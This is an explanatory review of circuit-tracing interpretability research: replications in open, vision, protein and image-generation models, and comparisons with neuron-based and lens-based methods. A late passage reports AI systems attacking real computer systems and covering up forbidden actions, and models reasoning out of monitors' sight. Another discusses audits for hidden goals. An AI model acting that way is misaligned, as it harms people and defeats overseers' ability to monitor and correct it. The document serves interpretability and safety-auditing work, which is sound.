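Two months after the release, 18 researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report on their attempts to reproduce and extend the method. By then, EleutherAI had released its own library and Goodfire had written one for internal use, bringing the number of separate implementations to three. Lin reports that four teams shared the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder.

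Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the graphs from small models are generally sensible and reproduce many of the original findings, though the graphs have some gaps and some parts that nobody can interpret. They also found the behaviours less exciting than Haiku's, because small models can do less. Several groups wrote their own code and trained their own transcoders, so their combined results support the method more than any single replication does. These results don't confirm the particular circuits in Haiku, which no outside group could examine.

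The report's most practical advice is about how to get a graph with few nodes. One can train a transcoder that activates few features or prune more heavily afterwards. The researchers pruned graphs from transcoders of varying sparsity and found that a mixture works best. They recommend training with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, or 100 to 200 per token for a pruned graph with 20. Anthropic's default thresholds, which remove about nine nodes in ten, are at the upper end of this range.

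They also compared activation functions. JumpReLU gave the best CLTs on GPT-2 but needed careful tuning, because the strength of the sparsity penalty, the coefficient inside the tanh and the learning rate all affect one another. TopK lets researchers set the number of active features directly, so it is a reasonable choice for groups that can't do many trial runs.

The report also raises an objection to the method beyond missing features. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving the information in a model's activity, but not the geometry, which is how the representations of related things are arranged. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix, with neighbouring numbers close together, but attribution graphs of addition show separate lookup features. The researchers say that transcoders can "shatter" such a structure, so that a single curve appears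 as many unrelated pieces. The pieces may reproduce the right sum on every prompt without showing the pattern that connects them.

Looking at one prompt at a time makes this harder to notice. The researchers compare a graph to an execution trace, a record of the steps a program took on one input. A graph for 57 + 39 doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. They suggest merging graphs from many related prompts, or training new kinds of replacement model that preserve the geometry from the start.

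Different people signed each part of the report, and their emphasis differs, though none of them records an open disagreement. Lindsey, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Tom McGrath of Goodfire argue that existing tools are good enough to answer many important questions, and that researchers should spend more time using them. Hanna, Ameisen and Goodfire's Owen Lewis write that error nodes are often too common for anyone to trace the important circuits. In the part on future work, Nanda and Lindsey list several other ways to generate hypotheses, including reading a model's chain of thought and watching how it responds to well-chosen prompts. They also ask whether researchers could avoid transcoders by training sparse models from the start.

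The advice conflicts most clearly on skip connections. In the joint report, they did not improve PLT graphs for GPT-2 and helped only somewhat on Llama-3.2-1b. Four months later, the Google DeepMind team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that they were "strictly beneficial" and recommended transcoders that have them. Callum McDougall worked on both projects. The results may differ because the Gemma 3 models are larger, or because a lower reconstruction error doesn't always produce a better graph. The team also suggests using transcoders with about 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000 when computing time is short, although the wider ones allow a richer analysis.

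The joint report leaves open why cross-layer connections help. One hypothesis is that part of what an MLP does is linear, and that a CLT's extra decoders carry earlier features through this linear part. If that were the whole explanation, a PLT with a skip connection, which also has a linear path, should do about as well as a CLT. It did not do as well in the researchers' tests on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1b.

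## What other researchers found with the method

Two of the Haiku findings hold up well in open models. Gemma-2-2b also identifies the state before naming its capital, and small multilingual models share features between languages. Rhyme planning is weaker in the open models researchers have traced than in Haiku. Nobody seems to have used attribution graphs to test the findings about false answers, refusals, misleading reasoning, hidden goals or diagnosis on another model.

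### The Dallas question in other models

The "Texas" step has the most support. Hanna and colleagues reproduced it in Gemma-2-2b on one pair of prompts, and Arora and colleagues found it in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Patel and colleagues also worked with graphs for questions about capitals, but only in one model with one set of transcoders.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma's graph, like Haiku's, has direct paths from Dallas to Austin. This shortcut therefore isn't unique to Anthropic's transcoder, though no published experiment has isolated it in either model.

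In small models, researchers have also found a mechanism that the Haiku paper doesn't cover. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded", depending on where the first clause ends. Llama-3.2-1B has features that track clause boundaries, and changing their activity changes which continuation the model writes.

### Planning one word ahead

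*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write both that word and a context that suits it. The study used per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so it doesn't rely on Anthropic's closed model. It isn't independent of the people behind the method, though, because Hanna and Ameisen also worked on circuit-tracer.

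In their simplest test, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and the model can choose "an" over "a" reliably only if it already represents "accountant" internally. In a second task, the model must choose "is" or "are" before a number, as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". In a third, it must choose the right Spanish article before a noun.

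| Qwen 3 model | Writes "an" where needed | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | sometimes, more often in the larger model | far fewer active when the model fails |
| 14 billion | over 80% of the time | many active whether or not it succeeds |

On the dog question, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", so not knowing the answer doesn't fully explain their failures.

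In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph, "accountant" features are active at the word "is". These features activate others for saying "a" or "an", which promote "an". To test this path on many examples, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it promoted the planned word directly or if the word occurred in at least five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. Switching these features off made "an" less likely in cases the model had gotten right. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had gotten wrong, while boosting random features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which is so common that the model presumably needs no plan to write it.

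The "accountant" features raise the score of "an" mostly through other features, not directly. When the researchers changed them while holding all other features fixed, the effects were much weaker. The models also use planning features for "is 1", which fits poorly with the explanation that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. The results for Spanish articles were less successful. The planning features on that task respond to the English noun, which has no grammatical gender and so can't determine the article by itself.

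### Rhyming couplets in Qwen

These tasks involve planning one word ahead, but Haiku chose "rabbit" before writing the line that ended with it. For a closer comparison, Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen model write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, which avoided famous couplets that the models might have memorised. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent of them with a full rhyme, or about 80 per cent if a matching vowel also counted. They then computed graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model.

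The larger models have a recognisable rhyming circuit, but it differs from Haiku's. Features for the rhyme's sound are active at the end of the first line, but the model begins the second line with little sign of a plan. Towards the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. These heads carry the sound forward, and the model produces a word that fits it. In Haiku, features for particular words were active before the second line began.

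To test whether the models planned ahead, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time. That is a substantial effect, because they rhymed only about 60 per cent of the time without the intervention.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the line written under this steering and the line the model had originally written, then had the steered model complete each one. If steering had made the model build its line towards the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the new line than after the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both.

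The researchers found features for a specific upcoming word in a small minority of couplets, often where other words need to lead up to it. A feature for saying "night", for example, can be active before "in the night". They steered the models with such features on 100 passages from children's stories. Larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word, but few outputs were coherent while also containing the word and preparing for it.

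This qualifies the Haiku result without contradicting it. Haiku may plan further ahead because it is more capable, which would fit the trend within Qwen. The tests also differ, since the Qwen study injected a sound and the Haiku study injected a word. A sound allows many endings, so it gives the model a less specific target to write towards.

Smaller models show even less planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave Haiku's carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Suppressing features for "habit" didn't change the words before it. Those words should have changed if the model had planned to end on "habit." This study used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders.

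Jacopin tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and six cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in seven combinations. Injecting a rhyme feature raised the new word's probability enough to matter in only two combinations, to 48 and 85 per cent, and only right before the rhyme. Jacopin found the features by their outputs and not through attribution graphs, so the search could have missed a plan stored in other features. Jacopin also ran a test without this limitation, replacing the model's whole internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Models this small therefore seem to keep no usable plan at the line break, at least on these poems.

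### Languages without a dominant one

Hanna and colleagues found separate features for basketball and Spanish in Gemma-2-2b on the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al". When they suppressed the Spanish features throughout the text, the model continued in English and still wrote about basketball. This matches Haiku's separation of meaning from language, but the result comes from only one prompt.

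*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* tests how the mix of languages in the training data affects the result, which nobody can test on Haiku. The researchers trained four 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters and four 4-layer models with about 69 million on text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20 to 90 per cent of the text, depending on the model, and the other languages shared the rest equally. They trained a ninth model without any English. They then trained a CLT for each model on equal amounts of every language, so that the transcoder wouldn't favour English.

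They scored each feature by how evenly its activity is spread over the five languages:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l} p_l \ln p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is language $l$'s share of the text sequences on which the feature is active. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the share of English. This agrees with what the Anthropic team saw in Haiku. Llama-3.2-1B had the same pattern, but the 4-layer models didn't, perhaps because they have too few layers for separate stages. The score alone can't prove that languages share meanings, since a feature for commas would also score close to 1. The attribution graphs give further evidence, because they show groups of multilingual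 features in the middle layers leading to particular words.

The model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't require English, or any other dominant language. The researchers call shared features an architectural property, but their evidence doesn't establish this because all the models they trained have much the same architecture.

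English still seems to have a special role in the output. A few late features are active on at least half of the tokens in a given language, and these features largely determine which language the model writes. English has fewer of them than the other languages, both in the trained models and in Llama. This fits the idea from the Haiku study that English is the default and needs less support. But English was the only language the researchers made dominant, so they can't say whether French would become the default in a mostly French model.

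The team tested the late features by switching off those for one language and adding those for another. The right word in the new language rose considerably in the ranking, but getting it to first place usually took further changes. Haiku's language switch worked in its first few layers, through features tied to the opening quotation mark. The smaller models have such early features too, but only on some prompts, so that part of Haiku's circuit may not be general. The graphs also show late language features receiving their input directly from early ones, but this is weaker evidence because CLTs can turn several steps into one.

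Even models trained on equal amounts of each language did better in English. The researchers examined more than 40 circuits, many of them for failures in Arabic, Chinese and German, and attributed the problem partly to the tokenizer. It splits many Arabic words into small fragments, so the first layers have to reassemble the words before doing anything else.

### Findings that remain untested

In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically studied refusals, jailbreaks or unfaithful reasoning with circuits. One reason is that small models don't do these things well enough to study. Hanna and Ameisen say that Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters struggle with tasks like the one in which Haiku worked backwards from a user's hint. Few larger open models had transcoders at the time, though Google has since released some.

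Other researchers have used graphs to study behaviour that the Haiku paper doesn't cover. For example, reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider what they have just written. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs that focus on what reasoning training changed in a model, leaving the base model's computation in the background. In the graph for one "Wait", influence came partly from earlier words of the same kind, which suggests that the model was copying a habit from its own text. The researchers saw no meaningful influence from the answer the model had just proposed, "70", so the graph gives no sign that it had spotted an error in that number. One graph can't show how often this happens.

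### Models that read images

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4B-it, which accepts pictures as well as text. A separate vision encoder turns each picture into 256 vectors, which the language model processes like tokens. For each of the model's 34 layers, they trained a PLT with 48 features active at a time, using a mixture of text and captioned pictures. They also had to let image tokens influence one another in both directions, because Gemma lets each image token attend to later tokens in the same picture as well as earlier ones.

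Labelling features was harder to adapt because image tokens have no readable content, unlike the words that activate text features. Yang and colleagues therefore mapped where in the picture the vision encoder was attending for each token, but these maps were often hard to interpret. Collecting examples for the roughly 1,000 features in one graph took 20 hours on an H100 GPU, while computing the graph took 20 minutes.

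People then grouped the features by hand into circuits for a few pictures:

- For a picture of Mars, features for the look of a planet lead to a feature that combines the look of Mars with the word. They also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, though the picture contains neither.
- For a sea otter, the graph includes a feature for sea lions, probably because the animals look alike, and another for the Pacific coast where sea otters live.
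- For a picture of an addition problem, the graph contains visual features for numerals and for ranges of digits, some of which resemble the features Haiku uses to add.
- For a hand with six fingers, the model answers "5". The graph leads from the picture through a visual feature for hands to the number five, and contains no feature for six objects.

The last graph suggests that the model recognises a hand without counting the fingers. It can't show whether the vision encoder failed to register the sixth finger or the language model ignored it. The transcoder might also lack a feature for six.

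In one intervention, the team suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those from a picture of Earth, and the model's output changed to match. But they ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the result shows that this modified model works as the graph describes and is weaker evidence about Gemma itself. Yang and colleagues conclude that features combining sight and meaning emerge only around layer 20, but their own addition example seems to have some much earlier. They studied too few circuits to support general claims about layers.

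### Models of proteins

In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) studied ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences (chains of amino acids). They used its smallest version, which has six layers and 8 million parameters, and trained a CLT on 5 million sequences.

They used the output of ESM2's last MLP to train small classifiers, called probes, to predict a protein's family or how well a mutated protein works. They were trying to explain these predictions rather than a next token. They then replaced the MLPs with the CLT and measured how well the same probes still performed.

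| Task | ESM2 | With CLT | With PLTs | With a small circuit from the CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein family (F1 score) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Effect of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The CLT recovers 89 per cent of the original performance on families and 82 per cent on mutations. The researchers obtained these figures using the attention heads' outputs from the original ESM2. When the replacement had to compute those outputs as well, its errors built up and performance fell substantially. The CLT outperforms PLTs by a large margin on families but a small one on mutations.

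The small circuits contain about 150 to 170 features on average, less than 1 per cent of the total. They retain 79 and 74 per cent of ESM2's performance, but the search normally stopped once a circuit reached 70 per cent, so the small number of features is more informative than the performance figures. Some features match known biology, including one that detects a three-letter pattern, HRD, in the part of a protein kinase that carries out its reaction.

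Tsui and colleagues also boosted features from the circuits to design new protein variants for seven laboratory datasets. Another neural network rated the variants from the CLT circuits better than those from the PLT circuits in 71 per cent of comparisons, but nobody made the variants in a laboratory. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* extends CLTs to ProGen3, which generates proteins piece by piece and so is more like the language models Anthropic designed the method for.

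### Models that generate images

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over several steps, running the same network at each step. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced FLUX.1[schnell], which takes four steps and processes text and image in separate streams for its first 19 blocks. They trained a PLT for each stream in the first 16 blocks and gave each PLT the current step number as an extra input. Without that input, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

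A picture has no single output token to explain, so each graph explains the activity of one feature at one position and one step. Because an image has 1,024 positions, the team merged nodes for the same feature at different positions. The graphs don't cover the model's last 41 blocks. For features in the image stream, about 30 per cent of the input comes from error nodes, which here include parts of the graph that the software didn't explore.

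The researchers first checked whether the method reproduced a known pattern, that these models rely on the prompt in early steps and on the emerging picture in later ones. In graphs for 20 features at each of the four steps, the share of influence from the text stream fell from 89.9 per cent at the first step to 5.4 per cent at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72 per cent of pictures when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two.

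The graphs also show features that suppress competing concepts. One is active on the word "dog" and suppresses cat features. Suppressing dog features alone turned a dog into a cat in 1 of 36 pictures. When the team also reversed the cat-suppressing feature, this happened in 13 of 36. The team used different intervention strengths in the two conditions, so reversing that feature may not account for the whole difference.

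Their most useful experiment tests whether using a graph to choose features works better than using a simpler method. Image generators tend to draw a red stop sign even when the user asks for a white one. The team suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and varied only how they chose those three. An annotator then labelled 240 pictures per condition without knowing which method had produced them.

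| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| Red only | 56% | 0% |
| Red and the three most active on the prompt | 64% | 0% |
| Red and the three that stand out most from a neutral prompt | 23% | 76% |
| Red and the three most often active with it | 77% | 22% |
| Red and three from its attribution graph | 82% | 14% |

The graph's features did slightly better than features often active together with red, but the difference in colour is not statistically significant. They had a clearer advantage in damaging fewer objects. The comparison somewhat favours the graph, because its three features had already worked on three of the eight prompts. On two other image generators, with a vision-language model as the judge, the graph's features had a larger lead on both measures.

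This is a stricter test than the Haiku case studies, which didn't compare the graph's features with the same number of features chosen in a simpler way. The interventions were also far stronger, at −80 times the features' normal activity. They failed when the user asked for a blue strawberry, because suppressing the features that made it red destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures.

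## Choosing between circuit tracing and other methods

Mazur and colleagues asked whether an attribution graph picks out better features than a simpler list does. Anyone studying a model must first decide whether to use circuit tracing at all. By late 2026 there were several other ways to look inside a model, some of which don't require a trained replacement model.

### The case for starting from a graph

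Lindsey and colleagues value attribution graphs mainly as a source of hypotheses that nobody would have thought to test. A researcher training a probe has to decide in advance what it should detect, but can generate a graph from just a prompt. In the rhyming study, the team expected improvisation, so they would probably have designed a test of the end of the second line. The graph led them to the line break instead. This advantage shrinks when researchers already know what they are looking for, as they did with the cosine problem.

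Training a transcoder for circuit tracing can take weeks, but a trained person can then usually understand a good graph in an hour or two. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic gave a longer estimate of a few hours per circuit, on prompts of only tens of words. If one prompt in four yields an explanation and each prompt takes two hours, a useful explanation takes about eight hours of reading. The effort may be worthwhile for a group that plans to study one model for a year, but it isn't for someone with a single question about a model that has no transcoders.

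Lindsey and colleagues think case studies are the best way to judge a method like circuit tracing, just as people judge a microscope by what it helps them discover. But a convincing discovery can still be false. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues say interpretability has the same problem. Sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

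The interventions on Haiku are a partial safeguard. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to also test each finding against an explicit rival explanation. An easy way to start is to repeat an intervention with the same number of randomly chosen features, or to run the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the model. The same advice applies to the alternatives to circuit tracing.

Lindsey and colleagues don't expect cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to be the best unit of analysis in the long run. They describe interpretability as still searching for the right abstractions, and hope to use the faults of their current tools to guide the search. A researcher can therefore accept their argument for exploring a model prompt by prompt and still look for a better tool than CLTs.

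### Using the model's own neurons

Researchers trained stand-ins for neurons because the neurons themselves seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car detector appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing information about the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

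In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of language model neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B now suggest that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many apparent extra functions developed from the main one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single function.

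A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many current models use neurons that multiply two readings of the residual stream $x$:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x),$$

where SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The first factor works as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector, so it can push the model either along $w$ or away from it.

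In November, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the team set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

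Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits by function. Most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents also wrote a description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a judge model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. This test was easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers used the description to predict the neuron's activity token by token. They then switched the neuron off and put the predicted activity in its place, which undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. The result covers only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of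 their effect.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion by examining what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the token "John", as in John the Ripper (the tool) and the apostle John. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

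In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This doesn't show how many neurons do one thing in one context and something unrelated in another, which could happen because $a$ can be positive or negative.

The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent concepts related to the fact. A reader could understand the individual neurons but would still have to work out how they fit together.

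### What neurons would fix and what they wouldn't

Tracing through neurons would remove the most compute-intensive step, training a transcoder. It would also remove error nodes, because nothing would have to be reconstructed. The graph couldn't contain a shortcut that a sparsity penalty had created, since every unit in it would be part of the model itself.

Attention would be as hard to explain as before. The edges would also lose some of their exactness. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs, so each source has a definite share. A neuron of the kind above multiplies two sums. Suppose source A contributes 1 to the gate and 3 to the other factor, source B contributes 2 and 1, and the open gate passes its input through almost unchanged. The activation is then about

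$$(1+2)(3+1) = 12.$$

A alone accounts for $1 \times 3 = 3$ of this and B alone for $2 \times 1 = 2$. The remaining 7 arises only when both are present, so the researcher has to choose a rule for dividing it between them, such as holding the gate fixed.

Model size is the bigger obstacle. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons, or about 14,000 per token. The largest needed only 21.5 per cent, but it has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 286,000 per token. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models.

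For a ten-token prompt, a neuron graph of the largest Gemma 3 model would start with nearly 3 million nodes. The full graph would need one backward pass per node, or about 11,000 batches of 256 passes, compared with about 30 batches for a graph of 7,500 features in circuit-tracer.

Defenders of learned features can fairly reply that a person can't read hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one is readable. Haiku's largest CLT has an average of 235 features active per token. The comparison is unfair to neurons, though, because the 286,000 neurons preserve nearly all of the model's predictive ability, while Haiku's 235 features leave over a fifth of the MLP outputs to error nodes. A graph for a single output can also omit most neurons, and inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing that neuron circuits can be both sparse and faithful. *Comparing Sparsified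 MLPs and Transcoders*, which held the number of active units fixed, reports a mixed result.

Defenders can also question how far Goodfire's numbers generalise. Its sparsity test left untouched the one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. Nobody has yet run that check on the model Goodfire used.

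The choice of text matters as well. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for the same tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers care most about unusual behaviour, and a description that works on ordinary text may not hold for it. The post also proposes judging any explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt, a test that researchers have applied to few published circuits.

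Existing transcoders are still a sensible choice where they fit the model well, and neurons are worth trying where no transcoders exist. Neurons may also be enough for jobs that don't need a graph. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. A similar comparison between two CLTs is harder, since each CLT may divide concepts into features differently.

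### Reading internal activity directly

Investigators often want to know only what a model was representing internally at some point in a long transcript, not how one step led to the next. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens for this purpose in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns the model's internal state at a given layer and token into a list of words the model is poised to use, including words that never appear in its output.

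The lens starts from the Jacobian that connects the state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ to the scores the model later gives to each word. This Jacobian differs from text to text, so the researchers average it over a large number of token positions to get one fixed matrix per layer, $\bar J_\ell$. In outline, the readout is then a single multiplication:

$$r_\ell = \bar J_\ell\, h_\ell.$$

The lens can reveal unspoken concepts because it averages over many texts. Suppose a direction in the residual stream raises the score of "Texas" in most texts. On the Dallas prompt, the same direction helps produce "Austin", but the lens would still label it "Texas" because it usually raises that word's score. An attribution graph uses a Jacobian for a single prompt, so it can show what the "Texas" activity did on that prompt.

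Some positions have very noisy gradients, which distort the average. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, the J++ lens. This version groups similar internal states, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. The result is still one matrix per layer. In the developers' tests, it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. The code and a Neuronpedia demonstration are public.

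The lens targets a narrower set of patterns than a graph does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small collection of patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report on and can change when asked. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish these from a much larger volume of automatic processing, which probably includes some of the steps in Haiku's graphs. For example, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the method taught in school and not the steps in its graph, one of which, "the sum is near 92", doesn't correspond to any single word. A graph can include such a step and show its apparent causes and effects, which the lens can't. But the lens suits long texts far better, because it needs no transcoder and no decision about which output token to explain.

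Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic had already used on the rabbit couplet, describe a model's internal state in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's native language was not English. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. An attribution graph for one Russian token might have shown which words in the prompt mattered, but it would have been an indirect way to find the mistake.

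These autoencoders also helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The agents could find the root cause of the misalignment even when neither they nor the autoencoder had access to the data that caused it. By contrast, in the Haiku study of a hidden goal, the CLT's training text included documents about that goal.

The descriptions can be wrong, however. They sometimes include the claim that a text mentions a particular king when it only mentions his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They checked their case studies with other methods, including attribution graphs. The most practical use of a graph now may be to test a specific suspicion from a faster method.

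### Anthropic's change of priorities

The team that developed circuit tracing has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), the lead author of the Haiku study, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's main focus had been a long-term effort to understand models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This fairly describes the purpose of circuit tracing. The team now puts more weight on research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

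Circuit tracing is impractical for monitoring huge amounts of text because it takes a person hours per prompt. Monitoring only what a model writes may miss problems, since newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations in production, though they aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

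Investigating misbehaviour is the other priority. AI systems including Claude have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and which parts of the context drove its decision. Attribution graphs are meant for questions close to the second, so circuit tracing is still relevant despite the shift. But real incidents involve long transcripts and may have no simple cause. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and suspected that changes in training were responsible. Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

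A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team released its Gemma 3 transcoders that same month, so a laboratory can change its priorities without abandoning its tools. Still, the change means that outside researchers shouldn't count on either company to keep improving circuit tracing.

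### Which method for which question

The following table gives suggested starting points. If the answer matters, a good next step with any method is to intervene on the original model.

| Question | Method to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps led to this token on a short prompt? | Attribution graph with existing transcoders | Missing steps and error nodes |
| The same, for a model without transcoders | Graph of the model's own neurons | Very large graphs |
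| Why did the model attend to this word? | QK attributions | Competing words need checking by hand |
| What was the model representing during a long transcript? | Jacobian lens or natural language autoencoder | No causal path; autoencoders can invent details |
| Does a text contain a known kind of harm? | Trained classifier, or neurons if there are no labelled examples | Unfamiliar kinds of harm |
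| What did fine-tuning change? | Neuron-by-neuron comparison with the base model | Needs the weights of both models |
| Does the model have a hidden goal? | Natural language autoencoder, then other methods to check its suggestions | Finding nothing is weak evidence |
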